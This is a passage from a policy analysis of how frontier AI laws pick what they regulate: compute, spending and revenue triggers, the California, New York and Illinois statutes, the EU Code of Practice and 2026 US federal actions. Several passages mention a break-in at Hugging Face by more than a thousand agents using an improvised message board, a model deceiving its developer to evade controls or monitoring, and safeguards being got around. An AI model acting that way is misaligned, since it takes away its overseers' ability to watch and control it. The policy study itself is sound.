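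Bright lines suit cheap duties better, such as notifying a regulator or keeping records, because few companies would weaken a product to escape them. Open standards make more sense for expensive duties on a few large companies, which can afford legal advice and discuss difficult cases with the regulator beforehand.

| Unit | Type of avoidance | Cost to the avoider | Best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
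| Weights | Training just below a threshold | Very low | Power to designate models by capability |
| Weights | Moving effort to inference | Low for a few difficult jobs, high for a mass-market product | Tests with large inference budgets |
| Weights | Distillation | Low if a strong teacher is available | Counting substantial use of a teacher, then testing the student |
| Weights | Modifying a model below the one-third line | Almost none for most modifications | Adding up modifications and measuring changes in behaviour |
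| Agent | Splitting it among companies | Extra contracts and a less convenient product | Treating parts meant to work together as one product |
| Agent | Relabelling it | Almost none | Checking what it can do and how people actually supervise it |
| Agent | Frequent small changes | Almost none | Comparing each version with the last one assessed |
| Deployment | Disclaiming high-risk purposes | Almost none | Requiring providers to enforce their disclaimers |
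| Deployment | Keeping the system internal | Lost sales, unless it earns money indirectly | Covering internal use and protecting whistleblowers |
| Deployment | Serving users from abroad | Low for a developer with no local assets | Duties on local sellers, hosts and cloud providers |

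## Regulating the developer, and laws that combine several units

A developer can stay under a compute threshold by training a smaller model, but it can't easily avoid a rule based on its size as an AI company. Ball and Ramakrishnan therefore favor entity-based regulation, in which safety duties start from facts about the developer. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It counts only work on models meant to handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, so a bank's spending on fraud detection would not count.

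The billion dollars is only an illustration, and legislators could choose another figure or count only spending on computing power. A covered developer's duties would extend to how it trains, tests, stores and deploys its models, and to risky activities that involve no particular model.

### Banks and drugs

US law regulates many financial companies according to features such as their size, but it approves drugs one product at a time. Ball and Ramakrishnan think frontier AI is more like finance. A drug takes years to develop, and its manufacturer can rarely make it more dangerous once it has shipped, but a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product risky overnight.

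The parallel works well for closed models, because the developer keeps running them and can change the weights, filters or monitoring at any time. Published weights are more like the drug, so the decision to release them needs its own assessment, however well the company is run.

### Risks that belong to no model

Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several dangers that rules about models would miss. A foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build powerful models. An employee might sabotage the systems a company relies on for safety, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that was supposed to prevent this. Two models might be dangerous only in combination, such as a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weak model that has that knowledge.

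OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face supports the general point, because the decision not to run the company's monitors was as much a failure of management as of any model.

But the examples show only that *duties* should reach beyond models. A law could still choose which companies to cover based on their models, for instance by covering every developer that has trained at least one model with 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a possible intermediate step, though it would keep some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

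Their approach also avoids having to define what counts as a new model. A covered developer would regularly report any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to bring a substantial gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm, whether it involved new weights or a new scaffold. This is an improvement, but someone still has to decide which decisions are "major".

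### Who a spending trigger would miss

To count as a "large frontier developer" under current state laws, a company must have a model above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million. Three hypothetical companies show how a spending trigger differs from this test.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue | AI research spending | Large developer under state law? | Covered at $1 billion of spending? |
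|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research lab with no product | 3×10^26 | None | $3 billion | No | Yes |
| Retailer that trains one big model | 1.2×10^26 | $20 billion | $300 million | Yes | No |
| Lab that trains many efficient models | 6×10^25 | $2 billion | $1.5 billion | No | Yes |

The spending trigger does better on the first and third companies, which are plainly serious AI developers. It also lets start-ups know they are exempt without estimating compute.

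Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such a trigger to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because companies change more slowly than models. They are probably right about which companies are at the frontier, but a fixed dollar threshold also becomes outdated. If the cost of a given capability halved every year, a company spending $900 million a year could in three years buy what costs $7.2 billion today and still be exempt.

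A company might try to divide its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that the trick would be obvious because so few companies are at the frontier.

They are more worried about dangerous capabilities spreading to developers well behind the frontier, and admit they have no very good answer. Strict rules on possessing or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without close cooperation between countries. They recommend investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack. This would help against any attacker, including someone with an open-weight model or a foreign developer beyond the reach of US courts. Entity-based regulation is therefore mainly a way to watch the frontier, and other measures are needed for everything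 behind it.

### Three state laws with two triggers

The laws of California, New York and Illinois combine several units. California's law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The law therefore applies to any developer above the compute threshold, but some of its obligations apply only to those above the revenue threshold too.

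New York reached the same design in two steps. The original bill applied to developers that had trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power to train such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also covered some models distilled from frontier models. The governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an agreed amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the amendment replaced the compute-based definition of a large developer with one based on revenue. The amended text doesn't mention distillation, so it no longer closes that loophole.

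Illinois became the third state to enact such a law on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, explain that the Act goes further than the other two states' laws by requiring an annual independent audit. The table draws on the statutes and, for the Illinois dates, on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

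| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the safety framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| All frontier developers: transparency report | By the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model | Same | Same |
| All frontier developers: report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened | Same as New York |
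| Large developers: safety framework | Publish, follow and review every year | Same | Same |
| Large developers: summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set | Every three months, or on a schedule agreed with the state | Same as New York |
| Large developers: disclosure statement naming owners and contacts | None | Every two years | Every year |
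| Large developers: independent audit | None | None | Every year |

All three states shorten the incident deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Of the laws' requirements, the safety framework combines the most units. In it, the developer must explain how it protects unreleased weights, decides whether to deploy a model, manages risks from its own use of the model, and makes sure that staff follow the rules. One trigger therefore leads to duties concerning weights, deployments and the company itself. The framework's coverage of agents is weak, because none of the ten required topics mentions tools or scaffolds. The laws do mention other software in an exclusion, under which harm from a model combined with other software doesn't count as a catastrophic risk if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

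### How demanding the state laws are

Developers write their own frameworks, including the capability thresholds and the test for when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report. A developer can avoid some duties by setting lax standards. The laws prohibit materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a framework can be weak without containing any.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* addresses part of this problem. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and its pay cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. But the audit checks whether the developer complied with the law, which mostly means following its own plan, so a developer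 could pass by following a poor plan.

The penalties are also small for companies of this size. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that only just qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would break the law without facing them.

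The definition of a critical safety incident is probably the most serious weakness. It covers death or injury caused by loss of control or theft of weights, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The break-in at Hugging Face involved more than a thousand agents, but nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from it. The break-in might qualify only under a fourth category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether an improvised message board meets that test. A duty to report near misses would be much more useful, because regulators could learn from accidents before anybody died.

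### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU connects a model-level trigger to agents more directly. A provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk can use the Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show its compliance in some other way.

Under the Code's safety chapter, a signatory must test its model thoroughly enough to find out what the model can really do. That can mean giving the model tools, a good scaffold and extra inference compute. The tests should reflect both what a capable malicious user could achieve and how people are expected to use the model. The duty begins with the weights, but the signatory cannot meet it by testing the weights alone.

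The signatory completes a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. It also runs lighter tests at checkpoints it chooses in advance, which might depend on training compute, inference compute or the tools available to the model. After release, it gathers evidence from deployments, including through user reports and outside researchers. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious damage to someone's health.

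Under this design, the company that knows the model best does the testing and must consider scaffolds that others wrote. The design works less well for open-weight models, because the provider cannot monitor them on other people's computers. Because scaffolds keep improving, the checkpoints and monitoring matter as much as the first test.

### What the federal government attached its rules to

The US federal government took a different approach in 2026. Its executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, begins by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The order still directed three agencies, including the National Security Agency, to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. A model that reaches a threshold on this test becomes a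 "covered frontier model".

The order therefore uses a narrow capability trigger. A model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass it, but also for outsiders to check whether the government applies it consistently.

Developers of covered models can choose to give the government early access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other "trusted partners", according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). A May draft had allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14.

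The order creates no compulsory licence, and the president would need statutory authority to impose one, according to an analysis in Just Security. The administration reportedly finished the details of the framework in early August but did not publish them (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). Two months later, Conner (2026) found in the Lawfare analysis *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who had access to the framework, and whether developers could share models with foreign governments. A company that the government had not confided in would struggle to know whether it was expected to take part.

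### A rule for two named models

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter about Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a foreign national, even one inside the United States. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone, and restored them on 1 July.

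The order identified the models by name, much as the select agent list names organisms. But the select agent programme publishes its list and criteria, while Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that Commerce used no formal test or agreed threshold. The government apparently acted on a report from Amazon that someone had got around the safeguards. Customers were already using Fable, so the order also disrupted their work.

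The legal argument depends on the difference between having the weights and having access to the model. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it to that person's country. Giving them a copy of the weights probably qualifies, because the weights are the technology. A person who types a question into Claude doesn't receive the weights, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

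Commerce could reply that users can extract some of a model's abilities by distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers that engineers can sometimes recover ordinary software's source code from the finished program, yet giving a foreign national that program does not count as this kind of export. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June. The company's argument on this point seems strong, though a court might defer more to the government on national security.

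An export rule for weights would have a clearer legal basis than one for access, but would do little about open models. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after weights are published, but only at certain chokepoints.

Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this under pressure from the administration and said such a process should not become the long-term default. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers, according to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (2026).

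The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the result a de facto system of compulsory preapproval. In practice, the unit was one company's latest model, and the duty concerned who could use it. Officials can act this way within days, which a legislature cannot do. But other developers learn little about what they should do differently, and a company has no clear way to show it has done enough.

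### Bills in Congress

Legislation could supply the missing rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers that did not take part would be barred from deploying those systems. The threshold is almost the same as California's, but the consequences of crossing it are far heavier, so developers would have a much stronger reason to stay just below it.

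Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. The Next Web reported that under this draft the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent another order like the one in June, but "imminent" is a hard standard to meet for an unreleased model. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called the draft too weak, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the section on state laws because the wording was not precise enough.

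In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* described federal legislation as unlikely in the near term and called the three state laws a de facto national framework. Congress could still replace that framework with a weaker one.

### Ways to combine units

A law with two triggers has to specify whether a company must meet both or only one. Suppose that, of 20 dangerous developers, 12 meet a compute trigger, 14 meet a spending trigger, and 10 meet both. The law would cover 10 of them if it required both triggers and 16 if it required only one.

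| Rule | Dangerous developers covered | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Compute only | 12 | 40% |
| Spending only | 14 | 30% |
| Both required | 10 | 50% |
| Either is enough | 16 | 20% |

The figures are invented, but whatever the figures, requiring both triggers misses at least as many cases as using one and raises no more false alarms. The opposite is true of accepting either trigger. The state laws require both compute and revenue for their heavier duties, which protects small companies but misses more cases. For lighter duties, such as registering and reporting incidents, accepting either trigger makes more sense.

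Neither version reaches a company that builds agents on someone else's model. A law can cover that company by adding a separate trigger for whoever grants an agent dangerous permissions. The model's developer would test the model in strong scaffolds and pass on the results, and the company running the agent would limit the agent's access and monitor it. The EU comes closest to this division of labour, although its duties for businesses that use AI depend mostly on the system's purpose. Canada's pathogen law also combines broad coverage with stricter rules for listed organisms, but it puts both sets of duties on the same laboratory.

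Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain both development and deployment in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. The difficulty is mostly deciding who is responsible for what.

### Do layers duplicate work?

Some duplication is easy to remove. A developer covered by all three state laws can send nearly the same internal-use summary to each state. California and New York may accept an incident report made under an equivalent federal rule. Illinois offers a broader exemption from its law, but only if the federal rule also requires independent audits. Testing is more expensive to repeat, so a business that builds on a model should be able to rely on the developer's results and test only what it has changed.

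Blurred responsibility is a harder problem. New York's law preserves a large developer's right to argue that somebody else may be responsible for a catastrophe. That is fair if another company was at fault, but after an accident two companies could each blame the other. Assigning each duty to one named party helps. Several companies may need to know that an agent can make payments, but one of them should be required to set the payment limit.

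A second layer of obligations is worth adding only if it catches failures that the first misses. If a developer's tests and a deployer's monitoring each caught 80% of dangerous failures independently, together they would miss 20% × 20% = 4%. If the deployer only read the developer's report, the two would still miss 20%. A legislature that wants layered obligations should therefore require the deployer to do something the developer cannot, such as monitoring what the agent does with real accounts.

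### Who would owe what in cases A to D

| Case | State laws | $1 billion spending trigger | Developer duties plus a permissions trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unreleased frontier model with many internal agents | Developer covered | Developer covered if it spends enough | Developer covered twice, as developer and as operator |
| B: start-up with many copies of a small open model | Not covered | Not covered | Start-up covered if its agents have dangerous access |
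| C: customer-service chatbot with no tools | Only the model's developer covered | Only the model's developer covered, if it spends enough | Same |
| D: altered open-weight model from an unknown source | Only the original developer covered, if large enough a run | Only the original developer covered, if it spends enough | Same, plus anyone who later gives the model dangerous access |

In Case A, New York and Illinois will require a large developer to file its disclosure statement even if it never releases the model, because the duty applies to developing a model. None of the three laws specifically requires the developer to check that a test environment is isolated before running thousands of agents inside it. A permissions trigger could require that check if it took account of access beyond the sandbox.

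None of the state laws apply to the start-up in Case B. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers. For the same reason, the business that runs the chatbot in Case C has nothing to file.

Case D depends on the wording of the compute test. The California and New York laws cover a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Someone who removes a large model's safeguards with a tiny amount of fine-tuning does not meet that test, even though the altered model came from a frontier training run, so only the original developer still has duties.
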